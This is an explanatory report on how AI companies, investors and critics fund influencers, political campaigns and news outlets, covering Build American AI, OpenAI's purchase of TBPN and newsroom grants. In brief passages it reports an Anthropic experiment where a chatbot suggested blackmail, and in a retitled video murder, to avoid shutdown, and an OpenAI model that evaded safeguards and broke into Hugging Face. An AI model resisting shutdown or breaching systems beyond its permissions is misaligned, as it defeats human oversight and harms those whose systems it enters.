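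X showed 33 million views for the essay when Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* covered the argument over it. By Thursday morning the count had reached 73 million, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of an interview in New York magazine. The magazine warned that X's figures are not always reliable. View counts also don't measure how many different people opened the essay or how many finished it.

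Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that he has also invested in the chip company Etched and in AgentRelay and AgentMail, start-ups that he hopes will connect AI models with one another. He had early access to GPT-5.3 Codex, the OpenAI model whose abilities prompted the essay. Shumer says on his website that he uses his audience "to shift startup trajectories" and credits one viral post with more than doubling the valuation of Groq, another chip company. This is a boast rather than a measurement, but it leaves little doubt that he considers attention commercially valuable.

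Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, quoted by Mediaite, mocked Shumer, who sells AI tools, for warning that the only way out is to pay for AI tools. Paulo Carvão wrote in Forbes that Shumer's essay reads at times "like a sales pitch", though he thought some of the advice sound. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* quotes Carvão and a Guardian article that recalled an episode from 2024, when Shumer announced a model called Reflection 70B as the best open-source model in the world. VentureBeat reported at the time that independent tests did not match his results and that he apologised for having "got ahead of himself". Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* adds that he had an undisclosed interest in Glaive, the company whose platform he said had supplied the training data. Shumer said he had invested only about $1,000.

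That history is a reason to check his claims about what models can do. The simple charge that the essay was an advertisement is harder to support. The shortened version never recommends HyperWrite, and the subscriptions it recommends earn money for OpenAI and Anthropic. Shumer benefits less directly, from wider use of AI and a bigger following. He also told readers near the start that he had spent six years building an AI start-up and investing in the field, although he did not list his investments.

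Shumer writes in the essay that people who still say AI progress is stalling may have "an incentive to downplay what’s happening". That may be true of some of them, but by the same reasoning he has an incentive to play it up.

In the New York interview, Shumer said that he wrote the essay for his parents and wanted people to have a chance to prepare. He acknowledged using AI to develop and edit the essay, and argued that its success proved how useful such help is. He was more cautious on the talk show TBPN than in the essay, saying that AI could do the work of a junior lawyer but that it would be years before it argued cases in court.

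Other critics thought the essay would hurt AI. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that AI completes complex tasks at record speed, but they call the essay irresponsible because frightened voters press legislators to restrict the technology. Both hold positions at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, and want more states to pass "right to compute" laws, which limit government restrictions on the use of AI. An essay that helps companies sell subscriptions can therefore also damage their political interests.

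#### The All-In podcast

On All-In, four technology investors discuss business and politics. One of them, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and stayed on as a co-host. That July, the podcast co-hosted the Washington event for the administration's AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) describes Sacks and the other hosts explaining the plan on stage and interviewing guests, including Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a company the plan affected.

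The New York Times later investigated Sacks's finances and, according to SFist (2025), found that All-In had planned to charge each sponsor $1 million for access to a private reception at the event, a plan that made the White House uneasy. The newspaper also counted 449 AI-related investments that Sacks had kept. His official disclosures list many of these as hardware or software companies, though they market themselves as AI companies. The total depends on how one defines an AI company, and it doesn't measure how much the holdings are worth.

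Sacks said he had sold his AI and cryptocurrency investments before taking the job. His lawyer called the New York Times article a "hit piece", according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, and Sacks complained that the newspaper moved to a new allegation whenever he disproved one. The government had given him waivers to work on matters that conflict-of-interest law would normally bar him from. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, told Michigan Public (2025) that these were "sham ethics waivers" not backed by rigorous analysis.

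In March 2026 Sacks left his post as White House AI and crypto czar because he had used the 130 days his appointment allowed. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to QOSHE's copy of an article from The Hill, *David Sacks says he's no longer White House AI, crypto czar*. In September he described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That month, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) used the name of the All-In podcast as shorthand for the president's whole approach to AI.

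Sacks is an investor in AI companies, a conservative who distrusts regulation, and an adviser defending his own administration's policy. Any of these roles might well lead someone to play down the dangers of AI and leave safety to developers. He was already a technology investor when the All-In podcast began, so we can't use earlier episodes to learn what he would say without the investments.

### What the incentives predict

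The table lists predictions, not findings, about how each arrangement would affect coverage of AI risk if money did influence it. The last column gives a result that would count against each prediction.

| Arrangement | What brings in more money | Predicted coverage of risk | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Another contract | Silence about job loss and other harms, even in unsponsored posts | The creator criticises AI as often as before the first contract |
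| Affiliate commission | More purchases | Urgency, with emphasis on dangers that a purchase seems to solve | Tools that pay no commission get equally warm reviews |
| Advertising | A larger audience and loyal sponsors | Dramatic promises and warnings, but mild treatment of sponsors | Sponsors get as much criticism as their rivals |
| Early access and trips | The next invitation | Launch-day reviews that cover abilities at length and failures briefly | Harsh reviewers keep their access and go on being harsh |
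| Shares | A higher company valuation | Urgency about adopting AI, attacks on rules that would cost the company money | Owners support rules that would reduce their own profits |

Commercial ties can give commentators a reason to emphasise AI risk as well as to play it down. A podcast whose income depends on audience size can profit from an episode on human extinction, while a beauty influencer with a chatbot contract has a financial reason to avoid the subject. Shareholders' incentives depend largely on the company. A shareholder in a firm that tests AI systems for safety would gain from a law that made testing compulsory, and so has a financial reason to emphasise danger and support regulation. Even a shareholder in a large AI developer might welcome a costly rule if smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

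Shumer's essay fits the prediction of urgency, since it presents job loss as imminent and a subscription as part of the answer. But it would read the same if he had no investments and believed what he wrote. Silence about AI risk is even harder to interpret. Earle built her following on videos about getting ready to go out, and nobody would have expected her to discuss the loss of control over AI even if Microsoft had never approached her. Creators who regularly discussed the harms of AI before their first contract would make a much better test, because we could see whether they stopped.

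## Who pays influencers to argue about AI policy?

Some groups pay creators to promote opinions about how governments should treat AI. Viewers could see which product Microsoft had hired Alix Earle to promote, but a paid opinion is harder to spot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, no federal regulation requires creators to disclose payments for political support on social media. Some sponsors want lighter rules for AI and others want stricter ones, and both sides receive money from the AI industry. OpenAI's president helps to fund one political network, and Anthropic funds its main opponent.

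### Leading the Future and Build American AI

The richest of these groups is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched as a $100 million network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to support friendly candidates in both parties and to oppose policies that, in its view, slow innovation or help China overtake the United States.

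By November 2026 Leading the Future had received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to election filings that Koltai (2026) examined for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay, describes that total as "contributions and commitments", so some of the money may only have been promised.

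Build American AI is the network's nonprofit arm. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported before the launch that the group planned to advertise on issues rather than candidates, mainly to win federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. As a dark-money group, it does not have to name its donors, but election filings show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*.

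That gift accounts for very little of the group's money. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026 and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Koltai, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million in total by November, including $40 million to two other super PACs. At most $12 million could therefore have gone to Build American AI, so at least $38 million of its cash must have come from somewhere else. Leading the Future's known donors may have given directly to Build American AI, or the nonprofit may have unidentified donors.

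### The "Team USA" videos

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was recruiting influencers through the marketing agency SM4. The agency had invited Lorenz to take part, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar invitations. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reproduced long passages of the article in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

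In the first of the campaign's two phases, lifestyle creators praised American AI. In an Instagram video in early April, one family influencer described how AI kept her organised and said it was important to "keep building it here in the US". At about the same time, another told her 412,000 followers that the country should invest in American AI to support innovation and jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI. A viewer who noticed the label could easily have assumed that a software company had paid for the post.

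In the second phase, the message was that China's progress in AI threatened American families. SM4 offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video, and Build American AI supplied sample lines. In one, the creator has "just learned" how hard China is trying to win. She worries that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

Whether China's progress would have those effects is debatable, but "I just learned" is a claim about the speaker's own experience, and the sponsor wrote it before choosing the speaker. A creator who used that line without having learned any such thing would mislead viewers even if every statement about China were true.

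Build American AI deliberately targeted left-of-centre audiences. Its briefing document for creators described those it already worked with as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" influencers and proposed adding left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune reported that the network would align itself with David Sacks's views on regulation. Sacks was then President Trump's AI adviser. When Lorenz asked Build American AI about the videos, a Republican operative replied. Many of the viewers the group wanted to reach would probably have discounted the message if they had known this, so leaving out the sponsor's name mattered more than it would have with a conservative audience.

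The offer, the sample lines and the two posts are solid evidence of a tie and of an attempt to shape content. But the price of one video is a poor guide to the campaign's size. At $5,000 each, 1% of the cash Build American AI held in August would buy 100 videos.

Some accounts of the affair confused the roles of the people and companies involved. The Tech Oversight Project's headline describes the network as funded by OpenAI and Palantir, but the donors listed in *The Influence Machine* are OpenAI's president and a co-founder of Palantir, not the companies themselves. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes the influencers as "part of" Build American AI, but they were outsiders working through an agency.

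### Half a million supporters

Build American AI also paid to recruit members of the public. Transformer found from Google's and Meta's advertising records that the group's sign-up advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026. By then the group was promoting its list of more than 500,000 people as evidence of "grassroots" support. If every name came from the advertisements, each one cost $1.00 to $1.20. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to one million people.

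Paying for advertisements to find supporters is ordinary practice, and the list seems to contain plenty of real people, but it is much less clear what they agreed to. The advertisements invited people to enter their contact details to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home. One read "Congress must act now", which could appeal to somebody who wanted strict rules for AI companies. But the group drafted a letter for supporters to send asking their legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

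Transformer suggests that the group was copying Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their crypto policies, organised local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. In Transformer's view, few of its members became serious activists, but they let the industry talk about "the crypto voter" instead of a handful of executives.

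Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival group Public First Action, dismissed Build American AI's list of 500,000 people as "vaporware". He has an obvious reason to dismiss it, and the size of the list can't show whether he is right. A better measure would be the share of people on it who write to a legislator or attend a meeting when Build American AI asks them to.

### The tracked links of Urban Legend

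Lorenz had a briefing document and an offer from an agency. For its November 2026 investigation of right-wing influencers, Model Republic had no contracts or payment records and relied mainly on links. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns against AI companies, but Model Republic put its data online, so readers can examine the posts themselves.

The investigation relied on links that can be tracked in the same way as affiliate links. Each click on an influencer's shortened link on X passed through a separate tracking domain before reaching the promoted article, and that domain received a code for the creator and the campaign. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, looked for posts whose links went through this kind of domain and found more than 8,000, most of them unrelated to AI.

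Dowdell had good grounds for connecting the tracking domain with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers. In 2022, WIRED identified an older link domain as the firm's, and links on that domain were already passing through the same tracker in 2021. Many of the newer links also lead to web addresses that give "urban_legend" as the source of the click, and none of the addresses lists another source without also including that tag.

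The evidence of payment is a little weaker. WIRED reported in its earlier investigation that Urban Legend pays creators for each click or action. In an archived copy of its terms from December 2023, the firm promises them fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm. Dowdell reasonably infers from this that Urban Legend probably paid the others too, though most of them have never confirmed it.

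Nobody has established who paid Urban Legend for most of the campaigns. One labelled post named Build American AI, but the other evidence is indirect. Some campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with links to Sacks. Several others defended Nvidia's chip sales to China or shared an interview with Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. Those campaigns benefited both Nvidia and the Trump administration, which had approved the sales, but that does not prove that either paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

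The content also fits poorly with a single industry campaign. Dowdell counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each built around a different link. The most common messages were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", or that the administration was right about China and chips. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, yet the firm whose tracker appeared behind a Build American AI advertisement was also spreading attacks on OpenAI. Urban Legend works for many clients whose aims sometimes conflict, so its influencers look more like a service for hire than a movement with one sponsor.

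Readers who clicked may have gone from a paid post to a paid article. The site Trending Politics labeled four of its five promoted pieces "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and the first tracked link to it appeared within two and a half hours. The Trending Politics labels are direct evidence of payment, but the timing at Upward News is only suggestive, because a firm could also react quickly to an article it liked.

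Udinmwen (2026) reported Model Republic's findings less cautiously in TechRadar, under the headline *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export to China*. The headline dropped the word "likely" and left out the campaigns that had nothing to do with Nvidia. The article's summary added that the influencers had reached 14 million followers. Such a total counts people twice if they follow two of the influencers, and most followers do not see every post.

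### Paying creators to warn about AI

Sacks blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The phrase is loaded, but he is right that funders who fear AI pay people to talk about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how these funders turned to online creators after a decade of grants aimed mainly at universities, think tanks and governments.

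The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent extreme risks from powerful technology, had funded 30 creator projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Creators apply with their own ideas, and the published terms of the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* require them to disclose the support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The terms do not require script approval.

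The institute still has a large influence on what gets made, because it picks the projects. It looks for creators who already want to raise awareness of AI risk, and since September 2026 it has given priority to subjects such as losing control of advanced systems. A creator who planned a series on why extinction is unlikely would be unlikely to get this funding. The institute says openly that it selects creators and projects this way.

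In February 2026 the institute also launched Protect What's Human, a campaign under its own name (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its advertisements praise the hands that built America, and its launch featured Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The campaign may have avoided focusing on extinction because the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, which the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, has found. Build American AI similarly talked to mothers about their children's data instead of about state legislation.

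The Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", Huxiu, 2026) accuses both camps of using the same methods. It describes a recruitment page on which a public relations firm, People First, sought builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for Protect What's Human. That would show that the campaign, like Build American AI, wanted messengers who seemed ordinary, but not that it wrote their words. Huxiu makes that charge about paid creators in general, but there is little evidence for it in this case.

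Huxiu also relays an account from the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who said in a September 2026 video that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn that AI would soon destroy humanity. The firm refused to say who was funding the offer. It had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. She turned the offer down. If her account is accurate, this sponsor wanted more control than Build American AI did with its sample lines, and was at least as secretive. But this is one person's account, and nobody can fairly attribute the offer to any of the groups described here without knowing who funded it.

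#### Sponsored episodes and fellowships

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pays for videos on channels that already have an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total by the time of the Inquirer's report. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A sponsor can therefore bring its subject to a large audience without persuading the host, though we can't judge from Green's doubts how balanced the sponsored episode was.

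Other programmes pay for a creator's time. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they published in that period was about AI's effects on society. It did not require them to reach a particular conclusion, and videos about automation at work counted. Mox, which planned a paid three-month fellowship for twenty creators, told applicants that each dollar spent on AI-safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, $5,000, the price of one "Team USA" video, would buy 600,000 minutes, the equivalent of 1.2 million complete views of a 30-second clip.

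Some of the pressure on creators to make alarming content comes from their reliance on advertising rather than from sponsors. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

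#### Grants to studios

The largest documented payments went to animation studios. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* records a two-year contract worth about $2.65 million with the German studio of that name, which makes educational YouTube videos. The money was for videos on humanity's long-run future and on subjects relevant to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Only some of the videos would concern AI.

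Rational Animations, another YouTube studio, received money earmarked for videos on topics including AI and AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million in 2023 and a two-year grant in 2024. The size of the second grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists €2.74 million, or about $2.98 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists exactly half as many euros, or about $1.5 million, in its record *Rational Animations*. Good Ventures may have paid only half, or one of the organisations may have revised its figure. Together with the Kurzgesagt contract, the grants total between $5.1 million and $6.6 million.

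Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI-safety work. Opponents of these funders argue that warnings about AI lead to regulation that favours Anthropic over its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates' warnings are not meant to help the laboratories. But he worries that many advocates are "too cozy" with AI companies to propose measures that would really hurt them. If he is right, the financial ties would show up mainly in the measures that funded creators leave out.

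Groups that favor AI regulation have also been accused of faking grassroots support. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, criticizes Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation among conservatives, for not mentioning on its website the effective altruists who helped to found it. If so, Humans First deserves the same criticism as the creators who left Build American AI out of their posts. But nondisclosure would not show that the group's supporters are fake, or that the people on Build American AI's list are.

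### Comparing the two sides

Opponents of strict regulation are well ahead in election spending. Leading the Future's $125 million is about three times the $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action. Each network has one super PAC that courts Democrats and another that courts Republicans. Koltai found that both networks praise or attack Trump depending on the audience, often in advertisements that never mention AI. Such advertisements may help elect legislators who will vote on AI, but they can hardly teach voters anything about it.

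For payments to creators, the comparison is reversed in public records. The grants to two animation studios alone exceed every documented payment for the "Team USA" videos and the Urban Legend posts. This is probably misleading, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, while Build American AI does not have to publish its payments.

| Who pays | Known money | Openness | Known control over content |
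|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million received | Names its donors in election filings | Funds super PACs that make their own advertisements |
| Build American AI | About $50 million in cash in August 2026 | Does not have to name donors; two creators left its name out of their advertisements | Gave creators sample lines and a brief |
| Urban Legend's clients | Unknown | Mostly unlabelled posts | Supplied the article to promote; control over the wording is unknown |
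| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | Does not have to name donors, though Anthropic announced its gift | Funds super PACs that make their own advertisements |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $8 million for its campaign; $100,000 a month planned for creators | Campaigns under its own name and requires creators to disclose | Chooses among creators' proposals |
| Open Philanthropy | $5.1 million to $6.6 million for two studios | Publishes its grants | Sets broad subjects |
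| Hossenfelder's would-be sponsor | An unspecified high fee | Refused to be identified | Wrote the whole script |

Neither camp is consistently more open about its funding. Leading the Future has to name its donors because it is a super PAC, but Public First Action, which wants AI companies to face more scrutiny, does not have to. Transformer notes that Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was a company then worth $380 billion. Among groups that pay creators, the Future of Life Institute has a clearly better disclosure policy than Build American AI, but someone would have to check the 30 funded projects to find out how many creators followed it.

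Build American AI's attempt to script what creators say is the best documented, since several people received the offers and the sample lines survive. Hossenfelder's story suggests that at least one sponsor on the other side has gone further. The known grants leave creators much freer to choose their words, but may make them more dependent on their funders. A lifestyle influencer can read out a few lines about China, collect $5,000 and go back to posting about children's sports, while a studio that pays its animators from a two-year grant has more to lose by annoying its funder, even if the funder never asks to see a script.

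Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and inclusion, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to the two camps has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. No group described here is offering to pay creators to explain those effects, such as how an algorithm turns down a mortgage application.

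## What happens when AI companies, investors or critics own or fund the media?

AI companies, their investors and their critics all have ownership or funding ties to American news organisations. Unlike paying for a single video, owning a show or paying a reporter's salary creates a tie to everything the show or reporter later publishes, including stories nobody foresaw when the money arrived.

### How media capture works

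Media capture occurs when news organisations depend so much on an outside interest that they cannot cover it freely. How close an organisation is to that point depends largely on what share of its income comes from the outside interest and how easily it could replace that income. A newspaper that gets 2% of its revenue from an AI company can publish a damaging story about the company and survive losing that money, but a start-up that gets 60% might not.

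Ownership is the most direct way for people with a stake in AI to influence the media. MediaJustice's *Media Capture*, a hostile account by an advocacy group, lists technology billionaires who have bought news organisations. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, financed the $8 billion merger that put CBS News under a company his son runs. Ellison is also building large data centres through Project Stargate, so his family gains when AI companies need more computing power. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI software, bought Time magazine for $190 million.

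These purchases establish ties, but they don't show that anyone changed a story about AI. MediaJustice also points to the Washington Post, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, which laid off more than 300 journalists in February 2026. Cuts on that scale leave fewer people to investigate AI companies, but also fewer to cover everything else. A struggling newspaper might make such cuts under any owner.

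A funder has less control than an owner because it cannot dismiss the editor, but it can decline to renew a grant or a licensing contract. Platforms can have power over publishers without paying them anything, because a newspaper would find it harder to give up readers who arrive from a search engine than to return a grant. MediaJustice cites an estimate that Google's AI-generated summaries have cut publishers' traffic by 25%.

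All these routes can lead to self-censorship, in which journalists avoid a subject without being told to. MediaJustice compares technology money to the cigarette advertising of the 1960s, when newspapers were slow to report the dangers of smoking. The comparison makes self-censorship about AI plausible but is not evidence that it happens. Such evidence is hard to get because self-censored stories are never written, and editors also drop stories because they are weak.

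### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a technology talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays host live for three hours every weekday. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, described the arrangement in a message to staff, which the company published as *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (Simo, 2026). She said that TBPN would continue to choose its guests, run its programming and make its own editorial decisions, and that OpenAI was "explicitly protecting" this in the agreement.

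Simo also wanted the hosts to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. The hosts could therefore help plan a product's publicity and then discuss the product on air as commentators. This conflict of interest would exist even if OpenAI kept a promise not to interfere with the show.

The acquisition also made TBPN financially dependent on OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, the show was profitable, had no outside investors and expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, which it hoped to triple in 2026. It would wind down its advertising business under OpenAI. The hosts would no longer need to please advertisers, some of which might be AI companies, but they would also lose the income that could have sustained the show if they fell out with OpenAI.

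Neither OpenAI nor TBPN published the purchase price. The Nation cites a Financial Times report that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and puts the audience at around 70,000 viewers per show. Even $100 million would be 20 times the show's expected advertising revenue for 2025, or more than $1,400 per viewer. OpenAI was about to give up that advertising income, so it clearly did not buy the show for it. Fidji Simo led the purchase after a series of public relations stumbles, according to The Information's *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast*.

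OpenAI may not have gained much influence by buying TBPN. In *The OpenAI acquisition of TBPN was really dumb*, the newsletter writer Simon Owens argues that TBPN's audience is technology founders who have already embraced AI, so there is nobody left to persuade. That is a good reason to doubt that TBPN will change public opinion directly. But founders also choose which AI models to build on, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to want their goodwill even if they need no convincing about AI in general.

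Coogan told viewers on the day of the announcement that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live. Axios also quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not expect them to "go any easier on us". Live broadcasting makes it hard for an owner to cut a sentence before it airs, but hosts can still choose milder words themselves.

OpenAI has a selfish reason to keep its promise, because the show would lose much of its value if viewers saw it as an advertisement. That reason is weakest when a story could cost the company more than the show is worth. The terms are private, so outsiders can't tell what TBPN could do if OpenAI broke the promise.

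#### Coverage before and after the sale

The hosts were close to OpenAI long before they worked for it. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, and the two had known each other for about 13 years. TBPN's *We're Interviewing OpenAI Leadership All Day*, an August 2025 newsletter, lists at least five OpenAI leaders as guests on one day.

OpenAI's rivals also appeared on TBPN before the sale. StationLM, an automated podcast index, lists both Altman and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as guests on 5 February 2026. Three weeks later, an episode title included the words "Anthropic Abandons Safety". TBPN gave OpenAI a lot of airtime and used harsh headlines about Anthropic before the sale, so neither practice would be new if it occurred now.

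The best published evidence about the show since then is Kyle Paoletta's *Autonomous agents* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Politicians from both parties called for investigations or legal action. On TBPN, Hays said that wherever people are afraid, businesses have a chance to sell them "commercial solutions".

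A critic of the deal might have predicted that reaction to a serious security failure by the show's owner. But the reaction is one sentence from a programme that runs for about fifteen hours a week, and TBPN was a business show before OpenAI bought it. Paoletta also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast OpenAI does not own, was more interested in the technical details of the same hack than in the legal questions, and compared the AI agents' coordination to the army of Philip II of Macedon. An outlook that many technology podcasters share could explain both reactions.

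Paoletta writes that TBPN's analysis stays close to what the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and he finds this unsurprising because OpenAI owns the show. But a host who simply favoured OpenAI would have little reason to help Anthropic, its main competitor. Axios raised the worry that executives from rival companies might stop appearing on the show. That is easier to test, by counting guests from Anthropic, Google and Meta in the months before and after 2 April, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

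Investors also produce their own shows. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helps to fund Leading the Future, makes *The a16z Show*, whose optimism about AI Paoletta describes as utopian. The firm doesn't promise independence, and listeners who know its nickname can tell from the title who makes the show, whereas TBPN's name doesn't suggest a connection to OpenAI.

The hosts of All-In are investors. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. All-In responded with an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" David Sacks asked what new evidence Coxon had offered, which was a fair question. His co-hosts then speculated that Coxon was part of a coordinated plot, but Paoletta quotes no evidence from them for this.

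### Grants from OpenAI

OpenAI also funds news organisations that it does not own. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, puts OpenAI's cash gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google gave. His total excludes several large one-off gifts. When he wrote, Anthropic had not yet started making such grants.

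Much of the money passes through two intermediaries. The American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, used its first OpenAI deal to fund 31 newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that a new two-year agreement will extend this to more newsrooms and give them wider access to ChatGPT's business products. The Lenfest Institute's fellowship programme lets newsrooms hire people to work on AI. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI promised the institute another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products. No other company contributed to that round.

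These grants mainly pay newsrooms to use AI rather than to write about it. Ben Werdmuller hired two Lenfest fellows when he was ProPublica's senior director of technology. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026), he says he never felt a need to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. He has since left ProPublica and says he is far from an AI enthusiast, which makes his account more credible. But he ran technology, not news coverage, so his experience doesn't show whether the money affects reporters.

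The sums are small for OpenAI but can be large for the recipients. If the American Journalism Project divided $5 million equally among 31 newsrooms over two years, each would get about $80,000 a year. A national newspaper could easily absorb losing that much, but a local newsroom with five reporters might have to lay one off. Local newsrooms are also the most likely to investigate a proposed data centre in their town.

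Tofel thinks OpenAI probably regards the grants as marketing that might also soften demands for regulation or taxes. He is inferring this motive, which OpenAI has not stated. His prediction that the money will eventually stop has better support, because Facebook once paid for a good deal of journalism and then withdrew. Google also largely reversed course, and Tofel thinks it did so because publishers showed too little gratitude and too much support for regulation.

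He trusts most editors to resist pressure from funders and does not tell newsrooms to refuse the money, but he wants those that accept it to spend more on investigating AI companies. He discloses that the American Journalism Project and Lenfest are occasional clients of his consulting business. That tie would give him a reason to soften his criticism of the grants, so it hardly explains his warnings.

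OpenAI has funded at least one news company directly. In January 2025 it agreed to pay for four Axios newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Axios also covers OpenAI nationally, and in its report on TBPN it warned that the show could become something like ordinary corporate marketing. One sceptical article is weak evidence of independence, but it shows that an outlet can take OpenAI's money and still publish something unflattering about the company.

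### Licensing deals

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for permission to use its articles, for example to train a model. MediaJustice writes that nearly every major American publisher has such a deal with at least one AI company. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth $250 million.

A publisher that licenses its articles to an AI company has less reason to be grateful than one that accepts a grant, because it gives something in return, but it may still want the company to renew the contract. MediaJustice argues that these deals tie newsrooms' income to the growth of the AI industry. The tie is clearest when payments rise with use of the articles. A publisher paid a fixed fee needs the AI company to stay solvent and want another deal, but does not earn more each time the company gains a customer.

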